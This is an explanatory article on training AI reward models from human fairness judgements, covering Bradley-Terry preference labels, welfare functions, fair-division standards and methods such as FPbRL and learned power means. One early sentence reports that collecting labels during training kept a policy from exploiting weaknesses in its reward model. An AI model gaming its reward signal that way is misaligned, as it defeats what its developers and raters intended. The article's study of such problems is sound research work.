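# Collecting fairness judgements from people to train AI preference models

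## Fairness judgements, preference models and welfare functions

In preference learning, people called raters say which of two options they prefer, and a developer uses their answers to train an AI system. When the options affect several people, the developer can ask which option is fairer. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*. One option gives the first of two people 3 units of benefit and the second person nothing. The other gives each of them 1 unit. A rater who judges by total benefit will pick the first option, because 3 units is more than 2, while a rater who judges by how the worse-off person does will pick the equal split, giving up a third of the total benefit. A rater's inequality aversion is how much total benefit they would give up for a more equal distribution.

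The training system needs a preference label from each answer, which records the option the rater chose or that the rater called them equal. One label is of little use, but a developer with many can train a model to predict the answers to new questions. Pardeshi and colleagues give the example of US health officials' decisions during the Covid-19 pandemic. Closing a school helps medically vulnerable people and arguably harms students and parents. Officials who weigh these effects may well follow some rule, but it is typically implicit. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that it is more natural to ask such people for comparisons than to make them attach a number to every decision.

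### The preference-learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop that later work on fair policies builds on. A policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot. The software selects pairs of video clips of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or reports being unable to compare them, in which case the pair is discarded. A neural network called the reward model (or preference model) then learns to score behaviour so that the scores predict the person's labels. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a score, adjusts the policy to get higher predicted scores, and the adjusted policy's behaviour supplies new pairs to compare. Christiano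 and colleagues ran these steps concurrently and found that collecting labels during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

With language models the options are usually two written responses to the same prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts the sequence with instruction tuning, a first round of training on how to follow requests, and the reward model comes after it. The last step carries an extra term. In the notation of Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, the policy π maximises

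$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score and 𝔼 an average over prompts and responses. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the policy's responses have moved from those of a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, normally the model as it stood before this step, and β sets the price of moving away.

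Labels record choices and the reward model produces scores, so the method needs a link between them. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption that the chance of choosing an option rises with its score advantage over the alternative, by a logistic curve:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A and B are the two options, r(A) and r(B) are their scores, A ≻ B means that the rater chooses A, and e is the base of natural logarithms. If the scores are equal, the probability that the rater chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 95% if A scores 3 points higher. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other.

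To fit the scores, the developer minimises the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \big[\, \mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

The sum runs over all labelled pairs. μ<sub>A</sub> and μ<sub>B</sub> encode the label: 1 and 0 if the rater chose A, 0 and 1 if the rater chose B, and ½ each if the rater called them equal. Suppose the model gives A a 73% chance. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so confident wrong predictions add the most. Human raters also sometimes choose wrongly when one option is plainly better, and the formula alone gives such errors almost no probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that an answer is random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

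Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these predictions, so labels determine only the differences between scores. Each option gets a single score, so the model cannot represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists such circular preferences among the known problems with preference data, along with drift over time and dependence on framing.

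### Welfare functions

A reward model can learn to predict fairness labels without anyone writing down what makes a division fair. A welfare function, by contrast, is a written rule that turns a list of what each person gets, u = (u₁, …, uₙ), into one number for how good the whole outcome is. Utilitarian welfare is the total, u₁ + … + uₙ. Egalitarian welfare, also called Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, is the minimum, which is what the worst-off person gets.

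Each misses something. As Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the total ranks (10, 0) above (4, 4). The minimum depends on one person only, so it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 5) as equal, although moving from one to the other harms nobody and helps somebody. Two families of functions cover the ground between total and minimum. The first is the power mean, here in the unweighted form of Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*:

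$$M_p(u) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p} \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad M_0(u) = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

At p = 1 the function is the average, which ranks outcomes for a fixed group as the total does. At p = 0 it is the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, which is high only when everyone gets something. The function approaches the benefit of the worst-off person as p falls towards minus infinity, and that of the best-off person as p rises towards plus infinity. Armstrong and Mattei include the latter case mainly for completeness. Pardeshi and colleagues use a version with a weight for each named person, for situations where some people's interests count for more.

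The generalized Gini welfare function attaches its weights to ranks instead of names. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards*, write it as

$$G_w(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

where u₍₁₎ is the benefit of the worst-off person, u₍₂₎ that of the next, and so on up, and the weights add up to 1. Nearly equal weights bring the function close to the average. With almost all the weight on w₁ it comes close to the minimum.

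A fairness label narrows the range of parameters that fit a rater. Choosing (1, 1) over (3, 0) fits a power mean with p below about 0.63, or a Gini function with more than two thirds of its weight on the worse-off person. Choosing (3, 0) over (1, 1), but (4, 4) over (10, 0), fits a power mean with p between about 0.63 and 0.76. Without labels, the researcher has to choose the parameters. Siddique, Sinha and Cao build a Gini function into the reward model in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and return to this approach in *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the 2023 experiments, each person gets half the weight of the next worse-off person. For two people, those weights give (3, 0) and (1, 1) equal value, a view about fairness that raters may or may not hold.

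Researchers in this area usually ask a fair solution to have three properties, which Siddique, Weng and Zimmer state as follows.

- Efficiency: no other available outcome gives somebody more and nobody less. Economists call such an outcome Pareto-optimal.
- Impartiality: people with identical characteristics receive similar treatment. For a welfare function this means that swapping two people's benefits leaves the number unchanged.
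- Equity: a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement, provided it is smaller than the gap between them. Turning (8, 2) into (6, 4) is such a transfer. This is the Pigou-Dalton principle.

The generalized Gini function satisfies all three properties. The sum of utilities does not satisfy equity, because a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one doesn't change the sum. Fan and colleagues note that power means satisfy the transfer principle for every p below 1.

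These three properties do not settle the choice between (3, 0) and (1, 1) posed at the start. Neither allocation gives one person more without giving the other less, and moving from (3, 0) to (1, 1) is not a pure transfer because the total falls by one unit. Functions that satisfy all three properties can therefore rank the pair differently. The theory narrows the choice to a family of rules but leaves how much total benefit to give up for greater equality to human judgement, which labels can supply.

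A welfare function can be applied to average outcomes or to actual ones, and the choice can change which policy it favours. Fan and colleagues imagine one policy that tosses a coin and gives everything to the winner, and another that gives each of two people slightly less than half. The coin toss gives each person 0.5 on average, so Nash welfare computed on averages favours it. But one person always ends up with nothing, so its Nash welfare computed on actual outcomes is always zero. Fan and colleagues judge actual outcomes for this reason. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer use averages, and observe that randomising can make a policy fairer. Raters who see a single outcome are judging something different from raters who see a summary of many.

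### Similar people and equal groups

A welfare function looks at what people end up with. Another body of work starts from decisions about people, such as loans or university places. Individual fairness is the principle that people who are alike in what matters for a decision should be treated alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turn it into a formula:

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y)$$

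Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how different they are with respect to the task. M(x) gives the probability that x receives each possible decision, and D is the distance between two such sets of probabilities. For example, if d is 0.1 for two loan applicants, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Group fairness compares averages across groups. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the people who get a favourable decision to have the same demographic make-up as the population. Dwork and colleagues give examples in which statistical parity holds and the result is still blatantly unfair to an individual. Equalized odds requires error rates to be the same for each group, both among people who deserve a favourable decision and among people who do not.

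A lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies both individual fairness and statistical parity, though it may be useless to whoever runs it. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, therefore goes too far in describing individual and group fairness as mathematically incompatible. Dwork and colleagues proved that individual fairness guarantees parity between two groups only when the groups are distributed similarly under d, a measure of how similar people are. When the groups are distributed differently, the two kinds of fairness conflict if the decision-maker also wants accurate decisions. So d affects whether they conflict, and Dwork and colleagues count obtaining it among the most challenging parts of their framework. Raters' judgements about who resembles whom are one possible source of d.

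### Standards for dividing goods

Fair division, a field shared by economics and computer science, studies how to split goods among people who value them differently. Its standards use only each person's own valuations, so they don't require deciding whether one person's 5 equals another's 5, as the total and the minimum do. The table gives definitions from *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) and *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025). In the table, goods cannot be divided, and a bundle is worth the sum of its parts.

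| Standard | Condition for every person | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Envy-freeness | Values own bundle at least as highly as anyone else's | No |
| Proportional share | Gets at least 1/n of own value for all the goods, with n people | No |
| Envy-freeness up to one good (EF1) | Any envy of another person would vanish if some one good left that person's bundle | Yes |
| Envy-freeness up to any good (EFX) | The same, whichever good left the bundle | Yes for up to three people; unknown for four or more |
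| Proportionality up to one good (PROP1) | Would reach the proportional share with one more good | Yes |
| Maximin share | Gets at least what he or she could secure by sorting the goods into n bundles and keeping the worst | Not for three or more people |

The relaxed standards exist because the exact ones, envy-freeness and proportionality, cannot always be met. When two people want a single indivisible good, only one can have it, so no division is envy-free or proportional.

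An example from Amanatidis and colleagues shows how the relaxations differ. Three people divide five goods, which the first person values at 15, 3, 2, 2 and 6. In one division, the first person gets the two goods worth 2, the second gets those worth 3 and 6, and the third gets the one worth 15. The first person has a total of 4 and envies the second person's 9. The division passes EF1 because removing the good worth 6 from the second person's bundle would leave only 3. It fails EFX because removing the good worth 3 instead would leave 6, which is still more than 4. It also fails the maximin share test, since the first person's maximin share is 6. If the first two people exchange the good worth 6 for one of those worth 2, the first person has 8 and the division passes all three relaxed tests. The first person still has less than a proportional share, which is 28 divided by 3, or about 9.3.

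Much recent work addresses the open question of whether an EFX division always exists. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (2026) reports that existence is known for four people only with up to nine goods. *EFX Need Not Exist* (2026) gives a counterexample with three people and eight goods, but in it the value of a bundle is not the sum of the values of its goods. EF1 is also linked to welfare functions, because a division that maximises Nash welfare always passes EF1 and is Pareto-optimal.

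### Other things called fairness

Here, a fairness judgement is a rater's view of which way of dividing something or treating people is fairer. Papers on reward models often use "fairness" to mean something else.

One such use concerns whether a reward model is equally accurate for different groups. Choi and colleagues train reward models under constraints such as demographic parity and equalized odds, so that the chance of ranking the preferred response higher does not depend on an attribute such as gender or race. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, study people with unusual tastes. On one of their two benchmarks, a standard Bradley-Terry model predicted 79% of choices correctly for majority preference styles and 31% for minority styles. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model was probably applying the majority's taste to everyone. Their method raised the minority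 figure to 74% and left the majority figure almost unchanged. The choices can be about anything, including tone or length.

Fairness can also mean balance among the scores a reward model gives. Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, treat reward as a resource that should be distributed consistently across different kinds of data. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains only the gap between the two scores in each pair, so a rejected answer to one prompt can score higher than a preferred answer to another. A policy trained to maximise reward may then drift towards whichever kind of data scores high. Ouyang and colleagues state that this differs from the usual concern with social bias, though their framework can cover that too. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tests for social bias and finds that average scores differ significantly between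 demographic groups in every reward model it examines.

Making a reward model equally accurate for every group and balancing its scores do not change what the raters think is fair. A model could meet both conditions after training on raters who all prefer (3, 0) to (1, 1).

### Why human fairness labels are scarce

Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand comparisons. At that speed, 700 labels take less than an hour. A rater can tell in a second or two whether a simulated robot is walking, but judging whether a division is fair takes longer because the rater has to read who gets what and compare several people's positions, possibly over a long period. At a minute per question, 700 labels would take nearly twelve hours.

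The question is also harder to prepare, because someone must first establish what each option is worth to each person affected. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that estimating these benefits is a challenge, though earlier work has done it in particular cases. Ordinary preference data are a poor substitute, because a label for the better of two chatbot responses combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and seldom concerns a division between people. A program that applies a formula can instead label any number of pairs at once, and Siddique, Sinha and Cao give convenience as a reason for using synthetic preferences in their experiments.

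## How fairness comparisons train a reward model

Suppose a rater chooses between two ways of treating two people. The first gives one person 9 units of benefit and the other 1, and the second gives each of them 4. The rater picks the equal split, although it delivers 2 units less in total. The rater may give extra weight to the worse-off person, or the developer may have misjudged the amounts, so that the first option is worth less to somebody than it seemed. One label isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so each method below assumes one part of the answer and learns the other from labels. Siddique, Sinha and Cao choose the welfare function and learn how much each person gets, while Pardeshi and colleagues start from known amounts and learn the welfare function.

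### A reward for each person

Siddique, Sinha and Cao's 2023 method, fairness-induced preference-based reinforcement learning (FPbRL), keeps the loop of Christiano and colleagues, in which a rater compares short clips of behaviour. An ordinary reward model gives each step of behaviour one number, but the FPbRL model gives each step a vector of K numbers, one for each person or objective.

To score a clip, the software first adds up the vectors of all its steps, entry by entry. It then applies the generalized Gini welfare function to the sum:

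$$\hat R(A) = G_w\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k} \gamma^{t-1}\, \hat{\mathbf r}(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

Here A is a clip of k steps, s<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step t, a<sub>t</sub> is the action the policy took, and r̂ is the learned vector. The discount factor γ makes later steps count a little less. The scores of two clips then go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the network to reduce the same cross-entropy loss as before.

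Siddique, Sinha and Cao set the weights for two people at 1 for the worse-off person and ½ for the better-off one. If the network has correctly learned the amounts in the two options above, (9, 1) scores 1 × 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5 and (4, 4) scores 1 × 4 + ½ × 4 = 6. With this half-point gap, the model predicts a 62% chance that the rater will choose the equal split. A model that used plain totals would score the options 10 and 8 and predict only a 12% chance.

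Labels train only the vector, not the weights of 1 and ½, and this causes trouble when the rater disagrees with the researchers about fairness. A rater who goes by totals, for example, might pick (9, 1) 88% of the time. To predict that, the model needs (9, 1) to score 8 against 6 for the equal split. Raising the second weight would fit the rater's choices, but that weight is fixed. The network can instead learn that the first option gives (14, 1) or (9, 3.5), both of which score 8. The rater's view about equality then becomes an error in the predicted amounts, and the policy applies the researchers' trade-off to those wrong amounts.

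Even when a rater shares the researchers' weights, their comparisons don't fully determine the vector. The outcomes (5, 3) and (9, 1) both score 5.5, so comparing each with (4, 4) cannot distinguish them. Longer clips help because the welfare function applies to the sum of the steps. Giving the same person a unit twice produces (2, 0), which scores 1, while giving each person one unit produces (1, 1), which scores 1.5. A network that has confused the recipients will be bad at predicting which of these clips a rater prefers.

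*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty with objectives such as speed and energy use, where a label constrains only one weighted combination of the objectives. It varies the weights slightly from one question to the next, so that the labels also cover other combinations. This is easy to do in *LEMUR* because its teachers are defined by lists of weights, which a program can change. A person would have to judge a pair as if the worse-off mattered a little less than he or she really thinks, which is a strange thing to ask.

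Another approach lets the rater decline the trade-off. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow the answer "incomparable" when neither option dominates the other, as with (9, 1) and (4, 4), where each person does better under a different option. This answer gives information about the amounts without committing the rater to a view on equality, but it makes training harder. They prove that no model meeting their requirements has a loss that is convex in the difference between the options' utilities, so training can settle on a fit that is not the best one. Their bound on the error also includes a term that does not vanish.

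### The policy update

Once the vector is in place, FPbRL trains the policy π to maximise G<sub>w</sub>(J(π)), where J(π) lists the average total benefit that each person gets under the policy. The direction of each update follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta\, G_w(J(\pi_\theta)) = w_\sigma^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)$$

The symbol θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and w<sub>σ</sub> is the list of weights rearranged so that the person currently worst off gets the largest. If the current policy gives two people 9 and 1 on average, an extra unit for the second person adds 1 to welfare and an extra unit for the first adds ½. Training therefore favours changes that take up to two units from the first person for each unit they give the second. The weights swap if the second person overtakes the first.

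Siddique, Sinha and Cao make these updates with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step. They chose a policy-gradient method because new labels keep changing the reward model during training.

Maximising a Gini function does not guarantee an even result. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, tested it with known rewards in a simulated field of four crops. Ordinary PPO collected 700 units of reward, nearly all from one crop. PPO with the Gini function collected 483, but reward from the least-harvested crop rose from 0.01 to 52. Another algorithm, A2C, still harvested almost only one crop when it used the same function. So a policy trained on fairness labels may turn out unfair even if the labels are sound.

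### Otters, minerals and traffic

Siddique, Sinha and Cao tested FPbRL in three simulated environments.

- Species conservation: the policy manages sea otters and the northern abalone they eat, both of which are endangered. It can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against poaching, combine the last two at half strength, or do nothing. The vector has two entries, one for each species' population density.
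- Resource gathering: the policy moves around a 5 × 5 grid collecting gold, gems and stones. Gold and gems are worth 1 and stones 0.4, but the grid holds two stones and only one of each of the others. Whatever the policy collects reappears elsewhere.
- Traffic control: the policy sets the lights at a simulated eight-lane junction, and the vector has one entry for the waiting time on each of the four sides.

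FPbRL had higher Gini welfare than both ordinary PPO and preference learning with a single reward number in all three environments, measured over 100 test runs. It also had the lowest coefficient of variation, which is the spread between the entries divided by their average. At the junction, total waiting time was slightly higher than with the other methods because FPbRL gave more priority to roads with fewer cars.

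The welfare scores are weaker evidence than they look, because FPbRL trains on the same function that the researchers use to grade it. The lower coefficient of variation is a more independent check. The labels were also synthetic, even in the 2026 version of the paper, which adds simulated teachers who make errors. Real raters might not accept the list of parties. Each side of the junction counts once, however many drivers are waiting there, so a rater who thinks of drivers instead of roads could reasonably call the busy road's longer wait unfair. In the grid, the parties are stones, and it is hard to see why anyone would owe them fairness.

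### Learning the welfare function instead

Pardeshi and colleagues reverse the problem. They assume the developer already knows what every option gives to every person, and they learn the power p of a power mean, along with each person's weight if that is also unknown. Their two learning tasks differ in what the decision-maker supplies.

In one task, the decision-maker gives each option a welfare value. With equal weights, the power mean of (9, 1) is 3 at p = 0, 4 at p = 0.5 and 5 at p = 1. A decision-maker who values this option as highly as 4 each must therefore have p = 0.5. The power mean of unequal amounts always increases with p, so one error-free value is enough to find p.

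In the other task, the decision-maker only compares options, so each label narrows the range of possible values for p. Choosing (4, 4) over (9, 1) implies that p is below 0.5, and choosing (9, 1) over (3, 3) implies that p is above 0.

The same two answers also give a range for a Gini weight. If the worse-off person's weight is 1, choosing (4, 4) over (9, 1) means the better-off person's weight is below 0.6, and choosing (9, 1) over (3, 3) means it is above one third. Siddique, Sinha and Cao chose ½, which lies in this range, but a rater who answered either question differently would rule it out. *A Preference Elicitation Approach for the Ordered Weighted Averaging Criterion* (2022) describes a way to learn such rank-based weights from the solutions a person picks. The method looks for weights as close as possible to the ranges that could explain each choice. In most of the computational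 experiments, one observed choice was about as useful as five or more pairwise comparisons. The paper lists a study with real decision-makers as future work.

Pardeshi and colleagues express the number of labels needed to learn p as a sample complexity, the number of examples that guarantees predictions close to the best any function in the family could make. The table shows how this number grows with the number of people, d, leaving out constants.

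| What the decision-maker supplies | Weights of people known | Weights must be learned |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare values | No growth with d | d log d |
| Comparisons without errors | log d | d log d |
| Comparisons, each wrong with probability ρ | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² |
| Comparisons with more errors on close calls | No growth with d | d log d |

The last row measures error with a smoother loss than the two rows above it, so its entries can't be compared directly with theirs. Even when comparisons are error-free and p is the only unknown, larger groups require more labels, which surprised Pardeshi and colleagues. With two people and equal weights, a preference between two options switches at most once as p rises. In larger groups it can switch back and forth, so a single label can leave several separate ranges of p possible.

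Random errors increase the number of labels needed. If one label in ten is wrong, the factor (1 − 2ρ)² raises the requirement by a little over half. At three in ten the developer needs about six times as many labels, and at four in ten 25 times as many. These results are worst-case guarantees about how the requirement grows, so they can't be used to decide how many raters to hire. For two people with known weights and error-free labels, the theorem's bound on the extra error rate is still above 100% at 10,000 labels, which makes it uninformative.

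Errors that become more common on close calls are probably a better description of people. Pardeshi and colleagues model them with a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(u \succ v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau\,(\log M_p(u) - \log M_p(v))}}$$

A rater with a higher τ makes fewer errors. For a rater with p = 0, the equal split is worth 4 and (9, 1) is worth 3. The rater picks the equal split 57% of the time at τ = 1 and 95% of the time at τ = 10. At p = 0.5, the rater picks each split half the time, whatever τ is. Doubling every benefit changes none of these percentages, because the formula compares logarithms. In FPbRL, the same change would raise the chance of picking the equal split from 62% to 73%, unless the network learned smaller rewards to compensate.

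Pardeshi and colleagues tested this with data from a US nonprofit that sends donated food to hundreds of organisations. Earlier researchers had learned what 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipient organisations, wanted from each delivery, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. The amounts in the vectors therefore came from real people's judgements, but the fairness labels were simulated. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a p and a set of weights, generated noisy comparisons from them and checked whether their algorithm could recover both. The algorithm tried a grid of values for p and fitted the weights for each. The learned weights came closer to the true ones with more data and less noise.

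The method recovered p less reliably when its true value was −1.62 than when it was +1.62. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changes in p affect the loss less when p is negative. For example, the option (9, 1) has a power mean of 1.8 at p = −1 and about 1.4 at p = −2. Both are so far below the equal split's 4 that a rater with either value of p will nearly always choose the equal split. The method may therefore be least precise about the raters who care most about the worst off, unless the developer writes questions in which the others must give up a great deal to help the worst-off person.

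### Two raters who always agree

Learning p also depends on what the numbers measure. Suppose the 9, 1 and 4 are amounts of money. One rater cares only about total utility, but thinks money matters less to people who already have plenty, and takes utility to be the square root of the amount. For this rater, (9, 1) is worth 3 + 1 = 4 and (4, 4) is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so the rater is indifferent between them. Another rater, who treats the amounts as utility and is averse to inequality itself, with p = 0.5, is also indifferent.

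The two raters will agree about every division of money, not just this pair, because the power mean at p = 0.5 always ranks options in the same order as the sum of the square roots of the amounts. More labels of the same kind therefore cannot separate them. The same problem arises in economic research on income. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, note that when a welfare function over incomes favours equality, researchers typically attribute this to the diminishing value of money rather than to inequality aversion.

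The difference between the raters hardly matters if the AI system will only ever divide money among similar people, since both raters want the same divisions, but it does matter if the developer applies the learned p to something else. If the numbers were already units of utility, the first rater would choose (9, 1), because its total is 10 rather than 8. A system that had learned p = 0.5 from this rater's answers about money would give up some total utility for equality the rater never asked for.

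The developer could separate the two by asking whether going from 1 to 4 or from 4 to 9 is a bigger improvement for one person. The first rater finds the steps equal, since each adds one unit of utility. The second rater finds the step from 4 to 9 bigger, because it adds 5 units rather than 3. In principle, the developer could also ask each rater to choose, on that person's behalf, between a sure 4 and an even chance of 9 or 1. If neither rater has any further dislike of risk, the first is indifferent and the second prefers the gamble.

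Stating the options in units of wellbeing is more direct. Layard and Oparina did this with 2,068 UK adults. Respondents rated how important it was to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a ten-point scale, from different starting points. With the step from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median rating for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. Layard and Oparina estimate an inequality aversion of 0.48, which corresponds to a p of about 0.5. If that function also holds at the bottom of the scale, which they did not ask about, the median respondent would be almost indifferent between our two options even if the numbers are read as wellbeing. About a fifth of the sample said the question made no sense to them, and their answers showed no aversion to inequality, so 0.48 may be too low for people who understood the task.

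But changing the units may not fully solve the problem. In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, Greene and Baron (2001) had people judge distributions of money or life expectancy, rate how good each individual outcome was, and then judge distributions described by those ratings. People were again less sensitive to differences at the high end, as if utility itself had declining marginal utility. So a rater who prefers equal amounts of wellbeing may care about equality, or may be carrying over a habit from thinking about money. Estimates also differ between studies. According to Layard and Oparina, Cooper and colleagues (2026) offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction and found much stronger inequality aversion than Layard and Oparina's own survey did. I would therefore trust an estimate of p more if several kinds of question gave similar values.

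### Fairness over time

Most policies choose repeatedly, rather than once as in the examples so far. Suppose the policy can pick (9, 1), (1, 9) or (4, 4) each day. With Gini weights of 1 and ½, the equal split is the best choice on any single day. But over two days, alternating between (9, 1) and (1, 9) gives a total of (10, 10), while two equal splits give (8, 8). Alternating is better for both people, but a rater who judged each day separately would reject both unequal splits.

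A good reason for FPbRL to learn a vector is that a model with one number per day would learn 5.5 for each unequal day and 6 for the equal one, so its policy would never take turns. With a vector, the policy can add up each person's benefits over the whole period before applying the welfare function, provided the network has learned the amounts correctly.

The policy also has to take earlier rewards into account. Suppose the second person has already received 8 units and the first nothing. Adding (9, 1) brings the totals to (9, 9), with a score of 13.5, while adding (4, 4) brings them to (4, 12), with a score of 10. The unequal option is now fairer. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) give a similar example and conclude that policies need access to accrued rewards, the running total for each person.

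Fan and colleagues show how much a policy without this memory can lose. In their example, one of n people, chosen at random, first gets one unit. The policy must then give a unit to everyone but one person. A policy with memory leaves out the person who already has a unit, so everyone ends up with exactly 1. A policy without memory leaves out the right person with probability 1/n. Otherwise, someone gets nothing, which makes Nash welfare zero. With ten people, expected Nash welfare is 0.1 without memory and 1 with it.

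Fan and colleagues supply the history by keeping a running total of benefits outside the learned model and adding it to the predicted future benefits before each choice. In their simulated taxi service, this gave higher Nash welfare than using the same predictions without the running total. Siddique, Li and Cao instead include the totals in the network's description of the situation. Siddique, Li and colleagues do this too, and reward each step by how much it raises welfare. In the case above, welfare is 4 before the choice, so the reward is 9.5 for (9, 1) and 6 for (4, 4). Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final welfare minus the starting welfare.

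Raters need to know what each person received before the clip as much as the policy does. FPbRL applies the welfare function only to what happens within a clip, so a clip in which the first person gets 9 and the second gets 1 will score badly even if it corrects an earlier injustice. A rater who knew about the earlier days might label that clip as fairer, but the reward model couldn't represent the reason because its input leaves those days out. The simplest fix is to show raters each person's running total and give the reward model the same totals as input.

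### Average outcomes and average welfare

Chance raises a related problem, which Fan and colleagues illustrate with a coin toss. Suppose the toss gives either (9, 1) or (1, 9), and the alternative is a certain (4, 4), which has a Gini score of 6. The average outcome of the toss, (5, 5), scores higher, at 7.5, but each possible outcome scores lower, at 5.5.

By Jensen's inequality, the average welfare across runs can never exceed the welfare of the average outcome for any concave welfare function, such as the Gini function or Nash welfare. With a Gini function, the two are equal if the same people are worse off in every run, because each person then keeps the same weight. If luck decides who is worse off in each run, the average welfare is lower.

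Researchers disagree about whether to maximise the average welfare of actual outcomes or the welfare of the average outcome. Fan and colleagues prefer the first, which is harder to maximise. They prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in general, while an efficient algorithm can maximise the Nash welfare of average outcomes. Siddique, Li and colleagues argue that only the welfare of the average outcome properly guarantees fair treatment. But their training signal does not match this position, because the step-by-step rewards described above add up, on average, to the average welfare of actual runs.

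FPbRL's reward model scores individual clips, so it predicts that raters will prefer (4, 4) to either result of the coin toss. Its policy update scores average outcomes, which favours the coin toss. Training can therefore favour a policy even when the reward model predicts that raters would reject every clip it produces. Some raters may think that an equal chance makes the toss fair, and others may look only at who ends up with 1. To find out how raters judge it, a developer would have to show them the coin toss itself as an option, with both possible results.

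## Asking which people should be treated alike

The raters in the last section compared ways of dividing benefits among several people. Many automated decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant bail, concern one person at a time, and for these, raters can say which people deserve the same treatment. Individual fairness limits the difference in treatment between two people to d(x, y), the distance between them for the task, so it has no definite requirements until someone specifies d. If d is 1 for every pair of loan applicants, the lender may approve one of two applicants with identical records and reject the other. If d is 0 for every pair, all applicants must have the same chance of a loan.

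Few people could write d down as a formula. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, give the example of a recruiter who knows that good researchers in programming languages collect fewer citations than equally good researchers in machine learning. The recruiter would struggle to turn this knowledge into a formula covering every pair of candidates, but could easily pick out two candidates as equally strong. Questions about pairs also need little mathematics, so *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asks laypeople about individual fairness rather than group fairness, which would require them to compare statistics.

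### Who is closer to whom

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes a rater called a human fairness arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows enough about the task to recognise similar people. The arbiter answers two kinds of question. A relative comparison asks whether applicant a is more like b or more like c. A numerical question asks how far apart two applicants are, from 0 to 1. People have little practice at giving consistent distances, so the method uses few numerical questions:

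1. The developer picks one applicant, r, as a reference point.
2. The arbiter's relative comparisons sort everyone else by distance from r.
3. The arbiter gives numerical distances from r for the first and last person in the sorted list. If the two numbers are far apart, the software halves the list and asks again about each half. If they are close, everyone in that stretch gets the first person's number.
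4. The software estimates the distance between any two people x and y as |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

Suppose person x is 0.2 from the reference person r, and person y is 0.5 from r. The method estimates the distance between x and y as 0.3, but the true distance could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Apart from a small rounding error, the method never overestimates a distance. Underestimating is safer because a lender who keeps two applicants' chances within 30 percentage points also meets any looser limit. But two very different people who are both 0.5 from r get an estimate of 0, so Ilvento repeats the procedure with several reference people and keeps the largest estimate for each pair.

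A full table for 1,000 applicants would have 499,500 distances, whereas the number of numerical questions in Ilvento's method grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. But sorting 1,000 people takes around 9,000 relative comparisons for each reference person, or 150 hours of work at a minute per comparison.

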